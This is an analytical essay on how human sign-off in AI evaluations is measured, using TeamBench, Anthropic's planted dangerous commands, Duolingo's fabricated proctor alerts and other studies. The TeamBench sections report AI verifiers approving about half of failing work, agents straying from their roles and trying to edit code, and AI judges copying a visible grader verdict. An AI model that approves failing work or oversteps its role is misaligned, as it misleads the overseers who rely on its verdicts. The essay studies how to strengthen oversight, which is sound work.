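# Why human-in-the-loop evaluations should log overrides and review time

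## What a human sign-off is meant to show

A human-in-the-loop evaluation is a test of an AI system in which a person either judges the system's output or works alongside it on the task. The usual setting is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. An AI repairs a program or drafts a memo, a person reviews the result and decides whether to accept it, and the published score depends partly on that decision. Companies use the same arrangement outside testing, with an employee approving the AI's work before it reaches a customer. Lawmakers rely on it too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the EU AI Act as requiring human oversight that includes the ability to interpret a system's output, to intervene, and to override or disregard what the system proposes.

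Human reviewers can interpret context and spot subtle breaches of policy, as *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) points out, and few scripts can do the same. The paper also notes that manually reviewing every output makes evaluation expensive, slow and hard to reproduce. Reviewers are therefore always under some pressure to hurry.

### Judging the work, or taking part in it

In some evaluations, the person judges finished work. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, gave experts in the relevant occupation a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts wrote out their reasons. Even so, two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. The experts' judgments measure the quality of the work but don't change it, so a careless judgment makes for a bad measurement.

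In other evaluations, the person approves or corrects the AI during the task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes this as a person reviewing and steering an agent's actions throughout execution, where an agent is an AI that carries out a series of steps by itself. The score then measures the person and the AI together. If the reviewer stops paying attention, the score in effect measures only the AI, but the result keeps the same label.

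"Human in the loop" can describe many roles. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists setting a goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, monitoring a stream, stepping in during execution, inspecting the final product, and investigating an incident afterwards.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to act (awake and sober, for instance), and want to do the job properly. A reader who sees "approved by a human" tends to assume that the reviewer met all four requirements and examined this particular item accordingly.

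Faas and colleagues also ran workshops that show how loose the second assumption is. Twelve people with grading experience had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises, with 41 student answers to each, which left under 15 seconds an answer. Most began by re-grading every test themselves and found it inefficient. They later thought it more workable to check a subset, such as answers with zero or full marks, and one group favoured skimming. A sample of twelve gives little evidence of how common each approach is, but a reviewer could honestly record any of them as human review.

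### The terms, with one example

Suppose a parcel company's software has fifty small faults. An AI agent proposes a repair for each, and a reviewer decides what to submit. An evaluation session like this, in which a person works with one or more AI agents on a task, is called a *hybrid session*. The term comes from *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for teams of agents. Its small human study found that hybrid sessions often became little more than quick approval.

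A *sign-off* is the reviewer's recorded decision to accept a repair. It is a *self-attestation* when it consists of the reviewer's own statement that the work passes, with no outside check. For example, a reviewer might tick "pass" on a repair that nobody else has run.

A *deterministic grader* provides an outside check by running a script that tests submitted work against fixed rules and always gives the same result for the same work. One of the fifty repairs concerns a surcharge on heavy parcels, and the grader might test the repaired program on ten parcels of different weights. If eight come out right, the *partial score*, the fraction of the grader's checks that a submission satisfies, is 0.8. Kim and colleagues count a task as passed only when every check succeeds, so this repair fails. A reviewer who signs off on it has committed a *false acceptance*, the approval of work that is wrong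 or fails the grader.

Over the whole session, the AI gets 40 of the 50 repairs right, so the *AI-alone baseline* (its score on the same tasks when no person reviews its work) is 80%. The reviewer rejects or changes 8 repairs, so the *override rate*, the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers override, is 16%. Six of those 8 were among the 10 wrong repairs, so the *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, is 60%. The other two were sound, and the reviewer rewrote them only as a matter of taste. The reviewer accepts the remaining four wrong repairs, which are false acceptances. If all six corrections work, the final score is 46 out of 50, or 92%, which is 12 points above the baseline. Override rate and catch rate are easy to confuse, but calculating one from the other also requires the AI's error rate and the share of overrides that fell on wrong work (here six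 of the eight).

*Review time* runs from when the reviewer sees an item to when they decide on it. If a repair appears at 10:02:00 and the reviewer approves it at 10:02:09, the review time is nine seconds. A *planted error* is a known mistake that the organiser puts among the reviewed items to see whether the reviewer catches it, such as a repair that charges heavy parcels the light rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls these seeded faults and proposes using the catch rate on them as a sign of whether a reviewer is still vigilant.

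The last is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it enough. The reviewer notices the surcharge looks odd, assumes the AI must know the tariff, and approves.

### Two acts with one name

People use "override" for two different acts, and the difference matters in the surcharge repair. Under the rule, the surcharge applies only to parcels over 20 kg, but the AI's code also applies it to parcels of exactly 20 kg. The code fails because the grader includes a parcel of that weight.

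One reviewer reads the code, sees the error at the boundary and sends it back. This is an *override of the AI*, meaning that a reviewer rejects, corrects or replaces what the AI proposed. Another reviewer glances at the same code and passes it. This agrees with the AI but is an *override of the grader*, a verdict that differs from the automatic grader's. The reviewer may never have seen the grader's result, in which case the disagreement appears only when someone later compares the two verdicts. A log with a single "override" column would count both cases together, even though the first may be a sign that the reviewer checked the code and the second a sign that the reviewer did not.

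I is tempting to treat every override of the grader as a lapse, but graders have faults of their own.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some of the tests require details that the task never mentioned, so they reject working code. A reviewer who passes such code is right to overrule the script. Other tests check too little and pass incomplete fixes.

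Reviewers can also be stricter than the grader. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without being told where the changes came from. They knew that the code had passed automatic tests. Roughly half of the passing changes would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged). Each of those rejections overrides both the AI and the grader, and each came with a reason, such as poor code quality or a failure to fix the problem. The grader rarely rejected valid work; a small side check found this on 1 issue out of 27. How suspicious an approval of failing code looks therefore depends on the grader, and graders differ a good deal between benchmarks.

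Overrides of the AI also need to be sorted by type, because a reviewer who only changes how decisions are expressed can have a high override rate without catching any errors. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work, has a field for whether the person refined the expression of the same decision or substituted a different one. In the surcharge code, renaming a variable is a refinement and moving the boundary is a substitution.

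### The same score and the same label

Two hypothetical benchmarks have 100 tasks each. Both report that 80% of submissions passed the grader and that every submission was "approved by a human". In benchmark A, the AI is often wrong, and the reviewer reads every item and corrects its mistakes. In benchmark B, the AI is better, and the reviewer only clicks "approve" on each item. The figures below are invented.

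| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate (published) | 80% | 80% |
| Label (published) | Approved by a human | Approved by a human |
| AI-alone baseline | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong outputs the reviewer corrected | 20 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| Override rate | 20% | 0% |
| False acceptances | 20 | 20 |
| Typical review time | 12 minutes | 6 seconds |

The two benchmarks look the same in the first two rows, but their scores would differ if both used a weaker AI that gets only 50 tasks right by itself. If reviewer A still catches and corrects half of the errors, benchmark A falls to 75%, while benchmark B falls to 50% because its reviewer was never contributing anything.

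Even a reviewer who reads every item may not improve the results. Someone without the expertise could spend twelve minutes on each task and catch nothing, and the score would look just like B's. This is why the AI-alone baseline matters. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That average covers many kinds of task, so it doesn't show that any particular pairing does worse, but it does mean we can't assume that a reviewer helps.

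These rows are often missing in practice. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that authors often invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) states that declaring oversight does not prove that any took place, and calls for rejection rates, reasons and time spent. It adds that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, as the example of the reviewer who only renames variables shows.

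### Older research on supervising machines

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) helps explain why a capable person might click through without checking. It describes process plants and flight decks, where automation leaves the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who takes over in an emergency is out of practice just when the situation is unusual. Drawing on vigilance experiments, Bainbridge also held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers tried to force attention by requiring a written log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", and they can press an approval button just as inattentively. A deeper difficulty is that operators must judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because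 it decides better than they do. The paper is an old argument about industrial control and reports no new experiment. It may not fully apply to someone reading a finished document, who has no fast-moving process to catch up with. Mitchell and colleagues have since applied it to AI agents, arguing in a position paper that long use of such systems wears down the skills that oversight needs.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately. In their account, complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias produces errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice.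 Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias largely by where people direct their attention. They found both in experts as well as novices; simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. This research long predates today's language models, and a reviewer with an hour to check a document is not juggling several tasks. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that telling reviewers to check carefully is enough to ensure they do.

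## A benchmark that compared human sign-off with an automatic grader

In a study published in May 2026, Kim and colleagues kept each reviewer's verdict and the finished files from the session, and later ran an automatic grader on those files. The reviewers had passed nearly everything, whereas the grader fully passed very little. That gap is the study's most useful result, but the paper usually states it by comparing two mismatched figures, and its published results don't explain the gap.

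### Three roles and three kinds of session

TeamBench divides a software or data task among a Planner, an Executor and a Verifier. Each role gets its own container, a closed-off computing environment that holds only the files the role may use. The Planner reads the full specification but cannot touch the code. The Executor writes the code and runs commands but never sees the specification, only a short brief and whatever the Planner passes on. The Verifier can read the specification and the code but not change them, and writes the verdict. Kim and colleagues also did not let the Verifier run commands, so the Verifier has to read the Executor's logs to find out whether the tests pass.

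They enforced the separation because agents stray from their roles when only a prompt defines them. With prompts alone, AI Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code in 3.6 times as many cases as when the separation was enforced. The pass rate barely differed (42.7% and 40.5%), so anyone looking only at that would have missed the problem.

For the human study, Kim and colleagues moved the tasks to a website with the same file permissions. Participants chose their own task and mode. A Solo session had one person with access to everything. A Hybrid session paired one person with two agents. The person was evidently the Verifier, since the exit survey asks about the AI Planner and the AI Executor. A Team session had three people, one in each role. Eighteen people completed 40 sessions on 21 tasks. Kim and colleagues call this a pilot. Their target was at least ten sessions per mode on each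 of 20 tasks, or at least 600 sessions.

| | Solo | Hybrid | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Different participants | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Median duration | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Median explicit actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Attested as passing | not recorded | 16 of 17 | 11 of 11 |
| Full passes when re-graded | 1 of 12 | 4 of 17 | 0 of 11 |
| Mean partial score | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
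| Median partial score | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

### Approve, then submit

Nine of the 17 Hybrid sessions ended within three minutes, including one that took less than a minute. Five more took between three and ten minutes, and only three took longer. More than half of the Solo sessions lasted over ten minutes. These times cover whole sessions, so the review itself took the same time or less. Two explicit actions, one to approve and one to submit, are close to the minimum for a session, and Kim and colleagues describe the pattern in those terms.

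A low action count doesn't prove that nobody read anything, since a person can read a lot without clicking. But some of this work is hard to check at a glance. Judging by their labels, the Hybrid tasks included a race condition in a queue (a fault that appears only when two processes act in a certain order) and a statistical model with a data leak.

Speed doesn't seem to explain the bad verdicts in the Team sessions, which were almost nine times as long at the median. The human Verifiers approved all 11, and the grader fully passed none of them. But session length is poor evidence of review length, and the Verifiers may have spent little of that time on review. They sent the fewest chat messages of the three roles, a median of 5 against 10 for the Executor.

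### The 94% and the 0.79

Kim and colleagues compare the 94.1% of Hybrid sessions attested as passing with the mean partial score of 0.79, and conclude that self-attestation overstates completion. The conclusion may well be right, but these two numbers can't establish it, because one is a share of sessions and the other is an average of partial scores. The 15-point difference between them therefore doesn't measure how much reviewers overstated completion. If all 17 submissions had satisfied 79% of their checks, an accurate reviewer would have passed none of them. If 13 had been perfect and the other four nearly worthless, the mean would have been about the same, but an accurate reviewer would have passed 13.

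AI Verifiers are instructed to record a pass only when the work meets every requirement, and the human platform copies the agents' attestation procedure. The 16 of 17 attestations should therefore be compared with the 4 of 17 full passes (23.5%). The Wilson interval, which gives a plausible range for a proportion and works well in small samples, is about 73% to 99% for the attestations and about 10% to 47% for the full passes. These ranges are far apart, but both should be wider because the formula treats the sessions as independent and they came from only ten people.

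Reviewers passed 16 of the 17 sessions, but 13 of the 17 failed the re-grading, so at least 12 of the passes were false acceptances. If the one unattested session was not among the failures, reviewers accepted all 13. Their catch rate was therefore at most 1 in 13.

However, four full passes is a lower bound. A full pass also requires a submission to pass a run of pytest, a standard tool for testing Python code, in a container that the offline re-grading could not fully reproduce, so some sound work may have failed for that reason alone. How much this matters depends on whether the partial score includes the pytest run, and the paper is unclear on this. It calls the score "structural" and unaffected by the problem, which suggests the run is excluded, but it also describes Team sessions scoring 0.86 to 0.88 as one failing test short of a pass, which suggests the run is included.

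If the score leaves the test out, a Hybrid median of 0.86 means that at least nine sessions failed some other check. No more than eight could be full passes, so at least eight of the 16 approvals were wrong. If the score includes the test, a submission at 0.86 might satisfy six of seven checks and miss only the one that the re-grading couldn't run properly, in which case more of the reviewers were right than the table suggests. The Solo results are another reason to be wary of the full-pass column, because people with access to everything managed one full pass in 12 despite a median partial score of 0.90. The reviewers probably did approve too much, but these data don't show by how much.

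### What reviewers meant by "pass"

The 94.1% also doesn't measure reviewers' confidence. Someone can click "pass" while fairly doubtful, because the session has to end or because the work looks good enough. The study's closest measure of confidence is a pair of trust ratings, which averaged 3.71 out of 5 for both the AI Planner and the AI Executor. The quality of the AI Executor's work was rated 3.59. These scores are mildly favourable, but trusting a teammate is different from being sure that a particular repair works. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study that watched people do a task with an AI agent, asked participants afterwards about their confidence in the output's quality, separately from their satisfaction with the AI. A similar question would have helped show whether the Hybrid reviewers believed their own verdicts.

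The "overrode_grader" item in the Hybrid survey asked participants how often they had overridden the grader, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The mean was 2.41, and nine of the 17 participants answered 3 or more. Kim and colleagues take this as support for their finding about approvals.

It's hard to know what the participants were answering. A session ends in one verdict, so "how often" has no obvious meaning. More seriously, a person can only knowingly override a grader after seeing its result, and these participants probably did not see it. The stored verdict came from the participant's own click, and the grader scores in the paper come from a later offline run. The paper shows four screens (a profile form, the task list, the choice of mode and role, and the workspace) and doesn't describe a grader result appearing on any of them. But it also says that the workspace follows the same "grading"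 procedure as the agents' version, so a score may have appeared at some point.

If participants saw a failing result and passed the work anyway, then by answering 4 they admitted to doing so. If they saw no result, some may have taken "the grader" to mean the AI whose work they were judging, and reported overruling that AI. A high answer would then be a sign that they had checked the work.

The Team survey has a similar weakness. When asked what had most affected the outcome, participants chose time pressure in 17 of 32 responses, missing information in 14, and missed verification in only four. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the AI Verifiers, which often approved failing work. But the human Verifiers in the surveyed sessions had approved everything, and people who believe the work is finished have no reason to report that someone failed to check it.

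### The paper's own filter

Before reopening the data for analysis, Kim and colleagues decided to include a Hybrid session in outcome comparisons only if it lasted at least five minutes and the participant answered 1 or 2 on the override item.

Nine sessions fail the time requirement because they ended within three minutes, and nine fail the override item because the participant answered 3 or more. If the same nine sessions fail both, at most eight remain. If the two groups overlap as little as possible, none remain. Some of the five sessions that took between three and ten minutes may also fail the time requirement because they lasted less than five minutes.

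The 94.1%, the 0.79 and the 4 of 17 all cover the full 17 Hybrid sessions. They can be used to describe what happened, and the paper labels its survey figures as descriptive, but its protocol requires the filtered set for comparing Hybrid with Solo. A stricter rule allows a pass rate for a task only if at least ten sessions in that mode attempted it, and an overall figure only if at least eight tasks meet that bar. The 17 Hybrid sessions were spread over 11 tasks, so no task can have had more than seven sessions, which is below the required ten.

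The filter has a reasonable motive, because a ninety-second click-through is little evidence of how well a person and two agents can work together when the person tries. But quick approval is the behaviour the study reports, so a rule that removes it would bias the remaining data and hide the behaviour from anyone who read only the filtered comparison.

### Perhaps three minutes was enough

The Hybrid reviewers may have been sensible to approve quickly. Their sessions scored 0.79, against 0.80 for Solo, and took about a quarter of the time. A reviewer who notices that the agents do about as well as a person working alone, and who can't edit the code or run a test, has little reason to spend another eight minutes reading logs.

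The two scores come from different sets of tasks, though. Of the 20 tasks the study aimed to cover, five were attempted only in Solo mode and five others only in Hybrid mode. Some of the rest appeared in both, but at least half of Solo's ten tasks had no Hybrid session. Participants also chose for themselves, so one mode may have ended up with easier tasks. With only 12 sessions in one mode and 17 in the other, the similar averages could easily hide a real difference in either direction.

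If the tie is real and most reviewers did little more than click, then 0.79 is close to the AI-alone baseline. That would be a reason to trust the agents, but not the sign-off. People rely on the sign-off to learn which pieces of work are finished, and a reviewer who passes 16 out of 17 barely helps them.

Kim and colleagues could measure the AI Verifier's contribution by running the team without it, and they report that the mean partial score rose when they did. The TeamBench project page describes the averages as a tie, with the Verifier-free team ahead on most individual tasks. On its leaderboard of full passes, the effect of removing the Verifier depends heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 28.9% of tasks as a full team and 1.1% without a Verifier, while GPT-5.4 did better without one (34.4% against 27.8%). These results are mixed, but they are evidence about what the role contributes.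 The Hybrid sessions have no equivalent, since no published run shows the same agents on the same tasks without the person.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study by other researchers, shows what such a comparison can look like. In it, 54 professionals worked through simulated office days, some with an AI assistant and some without, and were scored on checks written for AI agents. People working alone met 39.6% of the checks, and the assistant raised a participant's share by 20.2 points. On the 27 tasks that allowed a direct comparison, the average agent working by itself beat the people, most of whom had the assistant, by 26 points on technical checks. On checks of discretion, such as keeping a confidence, its lead was one point, too small to distinguish from zero. The people were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times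 normal speed, so Barres and colleagues treat the human scores as a lower bound. Even so, a reader can see where a person might add something and where they probably would not, which is information the TeamBench sessions lack.

### AI Verifiers approved too much as well

Most of the TeamBench paper concerns all-agent teams, and their Verifiers had the same weakness. Kim and colleagues tried every assignment of three compact models to the three roles, running each assignment three times on each of 25 tasks, for 2,025 runs. Of these, 1,083 ended with both a Verifier's verdict and a grader's score.

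| | Verifier said pass | Verifier said fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passed the work | 285 | 20 |
| Grader failed the work | 384 | 394 |

The Verifiers accepted 384 of 778 failing submissions (49.4%) and rejected 20 of 305 good ones. More than half of their approvals (384 of 669) were therefore wrong. GPT-5.4 Mini accepted 36% of failing submissions, Claude Haiku 4.5 60% and Gemini-3 Flash 77%. On tasks that passed an audit of the benchmark's quality, the pooled acceptance rate for failing submissions fell to 38.7%, so doubtful tasks may account for some of the disagreement but not most of it.

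*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this rate should be reported separately. If W is the event that the work is wrong and V the event that the verifier accepts it, the share of all runs that end in a false acceptance is Pr(W) × Pr(V | W). Here that is 0.718 × 0.494, or about 35%. Only the second factor describes the verifier. The first depends on how good the workers were, so a better Executor would make false acceptances rarer even if the Verifier stayed the same. Overall accuracy (62.7% here) can also hide a poor catch rate, because it includes the good work that the Verifier rightly passed.

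The paper also gives a much lower figure, which comes from a different denominator. In 942 runs there was no usable verdict because of a software error, a time limit or a Verifier that never finished. If all of these count as rejections of failing work, the rate drops to 384 out of 1,720, or 22.3%. This makes some sense for someone who ships only approved work, since a run with no verdict ships nothing. But it makes the Verifier's judgement look much better than it was, because a Verifier that crashed did not catch an error.

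The human Hybrid reviewers let through 12 or 13 of 13 failures, which undercuts any suggestion that using a person as the Verifier automatically solves the problem. Comparing that result with the 49.4% figure doesn't show that people are worse checkers, because the tasks differed and the human figure depends on the re-grading with the faulty test.

All three were small models, and later results are mixed. Barres and colleagues asked five current models to read records of simulated workdays and say whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that had failed the benchmark's checks, though they had no list of requirements, so their job was vaguer than a TeamBench Verifier's. When a model approved a run despite a failed check that human reviewers had rated fair, its explanation never mentioned the lapse 47% of the time, described the act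 and called it correct 39% of the time, and named the problem but let it go 14% of the time. A record showing only "pass" would not distinguish these three cases, whether the reviewer was a model or a human.

Verifiers may catch more failures by running checks than by only reading. In *AgentProofBench* (2026), a test of checkers for agents that use websites, a model that judged outcomes directly accepted 31.7% of the failed ones. When the same model wrote checking programs instead, the programs accepted only 3.5% of failed outcomes, but acceptance of valid outcomes also fell, from 98.6% to 77.8%. *VerifierBench* (2026), which also tests programs written by models, traced most of its false rejections to programs that rejected every submission on their task. TeamBench's Verifiers, including the human ones, could only read files and logs, which may explain part of their leniency.

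### Judges who could see the answer

Kim and colleagues also tried to check the grader. They gave 285 runs to three AI judges to label as a pass or a fail. The judges agreed well, with a kappa of 0.74, when the material they read included the grader's verdict. When Kim and colleagues removed the verdict and repeated the exercise on the same runs, kappa fell to 0.07.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. For two judges, *AdversaBench* (2026) gives it as κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is how often they actually agree and Pe is how often they would agree if each voted independently at its usual rate. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When one answer dominates, kappa can be low even though the judges usually agree. With the verdict hidden, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 10.9% of the runs and GPT-5.4 Mini passed 9.5%. At those rates,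 they would agree about 82% of the time by chance, so their kappa of 0.27 corresponds to actual agreement of roughly 87%.

That imbalance makes the low kappa values look worse than they are, but it can't explain why kappa fell. When the verdict was visible, all three judges passed about 14% of the runs, as the grader did, so the answers were at least as lopsided, yet kappa still reached 0.74. Once the verdict was hidden, the judges no longer had an answer to follow. Gemini-3 Flash went from passing 14.7% of the runs to 53.3%. The other two stayed near the grader's overall pass rate and matched its verdict on 82% and 83% of runs, but a judge who failed every run would have matched it on nearly 86%.

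Kim and colleagues concluded that the judges had anchored on the verdict and declined to use either figure as evidence that the grader is right. Other experiments support this interpretation. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) showed AI judges a label and measured how much of the resulting change in their verdicts was toward the label. With a plain prompt and a true label, all of the change was toward the label for every model tested. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) attached a random earlier score, always below the passing mark, to the work under review without telling the judge it was random. The paper concluded that such scores compromise a judge's independence.

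People may not behave like language models, but the older research on automation bias gives little reason to expect them to ignore a verdict on the screen. If the platform shows reviewers the grader's result before they decide, they may simply copy it. If it doesn't, they have no result to override, so it makes no sense to ask how often they overrode the grader.

### Which overrides to log

Kim and colleagues do not appear to have published a larger human study since. The TeamBench project page, with leaderboard entries dated 6 May 2026, gives the same 40 sessions, though they released the website so that other groups could run more. Later work with the benchmark has used agents. For example, Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave agent teams a task with a shared limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, and teams that could see the running count exceeded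 it in four of five. Only software that refused the twenty-first command kept teams within the limit. The result is useful for understanding a cooperative Planner, Executor and Verifier, but no human reviewer took part.

Kim and colleagues recommend that human-in-the-loop benchmarks log override behaviour, based on the short Hybrid sessions and the high attestation rate. Their own survey item is about overriding the grader, which the re-grading already measures roughly, without a survey, by comparing each verdict with the script's. The published results contain no count of overrides of the AI. The re-grading works from the final state of each workspace, so it can't show whether any of the 17 reviewers sent the agents' work back, or had any of it changed, before clicking "pass".

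## Experiments that plant known errors

Even a complete count of overrides wouldn't have told Kim and colleagues how well their reviewers were checking, because they would also have needed to know how much of the AI's work should have been overridden. Claude Code, a coding agent, can ask its users for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate would be consistent with perfect review if 3% of the commands were harmful and users refused exactly those, but if 10% were harmful, it would mean that at least seven in ten harmful commands got through.

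When an experiment plants known errors, the organiser knows the right decision before the reviewer sees the item. Nobody has to argue about whether the work was wrong, and the catch rate is simply the share of planted errors the reviewer caught. That rate holds only for the kinds of error that were planted. It also needs to be read alongside the share of correct work the reviewer rejected, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%.

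### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, used this method on permission requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

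Each tester saw one dangerous command, and together they blocked 143 of the 1,053, or 13.6%. The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on this rate (the Wilson interval is about 12% to 16%). Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. These two rates come from different people, so the drop doesn't show that individual testers became less attentive. Those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

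Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same 1,053 commands. This check is a classifier that judges each command before it executes. The published totals let us work out all four combinations.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The check blocked 937 commands (89%) and missed 116. A person is most useful on the commands that the software misses, and the testers caught 6 of these. Adding their decisions to the check would have raised the total blocked to 943, a gain of about half a percentage point. The testers didn't know that they might be a second line of defence, and people who did know might look harder.

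There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to working programmers. Testers in a sandbox have no code of their own to lose and are paid to get through the session. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also gives no figure for harmless commands that the testers or the automated check refused in the experiment, so the comparison leaves out false alarms. Anthropic published the result in the post that announced the check as the new default for most subscribers, so it had a strong commercial reason to want human approval to look poor. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a slightly unlucky choice of commands to explain.

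Anthropic concluded that the automated check should replace most permission requests, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The software goes back to asking the user after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Ortmann Lee (2026), a software engineer at Duolingo, drew a different lesson from similar evidence. In the conference talk *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, Ortmann Lee argued that companies should redesign the reviewer's task. Coding agents lead developers to approve changes without scrutiny when they ask for a click at every file or deliver one enormous change at the end. Ortmann Lee would have the agent state its assumptions early, split the work into steps that a person can review, and slow the person down only where the stakes are high.

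Both positions involve abandoning the stream of small approvals. They differ on whether a person can become a good checker when asked a better question. Anthropic's experiment can't settle that because it tested only the old kind of request. Ortmann Lee's main evidence is an experiment at Duolingo that changed the reviewers' instructions.

### Fabricated cheating alerts

The Duolingo English Test is an online exam whose results affect university admissions and visas. One of its AI monitors checks for copy-typing, in which a test taker copies text from another source instead of composing it. The monitor measures the length of key presses and the gaps between them. When it flags a session, a trained proctor watches the recording and decides whether to uphold the alert.

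In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) attached fabricated copy-typing alerts to old test sessions and mixed those sessions into proctors' normal work without telling them. The AI monitor had not flagged these sessions, proctors had found no misconduct in them, and the test takers already had their certified scores, so a wrong decision harmed nobody. In this experiment, a proctor overrides the AI by rejecting the accusation.

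Each of the two rounds used 170 sessions. The paper doesn't report the number of proctors. This matters because each proctor judged several alerts, so a few unusually trusting proctors could pull the average down. Belzak and colleagues accounted for this with a statistical model that lets the tendency to reject vary by proctor.

In the first round, in January and February 2025, proctors rejected 50% of the false alerts. Duolingo then changed the guidelines. The old version told proctors to look for irregular typing, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. Because the alert was itself about typing, a proctor could easily treat the typing the AI had flagged as confirmation of the alert. The new version dropped irregular typing, added the presence of an external resource, and told proctors to uphold the alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In the second round,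 in July, proctors rejected 71% of the false alerts. In the model, the change multiplied the odds of rejection by about 2.4 (e^0.88).

That is a big improvement for a few lines of text, but the two rounds were months apart and nobody assigned proctors at random to the old or new guidelines. The sessions were also different, and the test's visual design had changed between rounds. The copy-typing monitor gave similar results for both sets of sessions, which rules out one possible explanation for the improvement but not the others.

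Over the same period, proctors went from rejecting 9% of genuine alerts, those the monitor had really raised, to rejecting 13%. This could mean that they let more cheats go or that they dismissed more of the monitor's real mistakes, because nobody knows which of the genuine alerts were correct.

The published figures fit the second reading well. If 18% of genuine alerts were false, and proctors upheld every correct alert and treated the false ones just as they treated the fabricated ones, they would have rejected 9% of genuine alerts under the old guidelines (half of the 18%) and just under 13% under the new ones (71% of the 18%). This doesn't show that the second reading is true, because the monitor's real false alarms come from people whose typing resembles copying, and proctors may find those harder to dismiss than fabricated alerts on ordinary sessions. If every genuine alert was correct,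 proctors using the new guidelines cleared four more cheats in every hundred. Belzak and colleagues suggest using simulated or confirmed cases of cheating in future, which would also test how often proctors dismiss correct alerts.

The proctors' catch rate also differed greatly between groups of test takers, which a benchmark that published only the average would not show. In the first round, proctors rejected 68% of the false alerts against Western test takers (American, Canadian and French), 40% of those against Indian test takers and only 18% of those against Chinese test takers. Under the new guidelines, the figures rose to 87%, 58% and 71%. Each group had between 15 and 30 people in a round, so the percentages are rough, but the first-round gap between Chinese and Western test takers is too large to be due to chance.

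The paper's abstract presents the proctors more favorably than the later talk does. It describes them as having rejected many of the fake signals, "50–71%", a range that combines the results from before and after the new guidelines. In the talk, Ortmann Lee called the first result a coin flip and a strong suggestion of automation bias, and added that these proctors consistently score above 90% on Duolingo's own accuracy measures. Ortmann Lee was right to treat 50% as the baseline. But "coin flip" is a slight overstatement, because the same proctors upheld 91% of genuine alerts and so were clearly responding to something in the recordings. The talk also omits the rise in rejected genuine alerts.

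### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to redesign review is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. It is meant to get reviewers who have already thought about the case to treat the AI's answer as a second opinion rather than a starting point.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an AI's advice about heart sounds. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made its advice steadily worse. The advice was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next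 ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning. Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before answering. The others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers.

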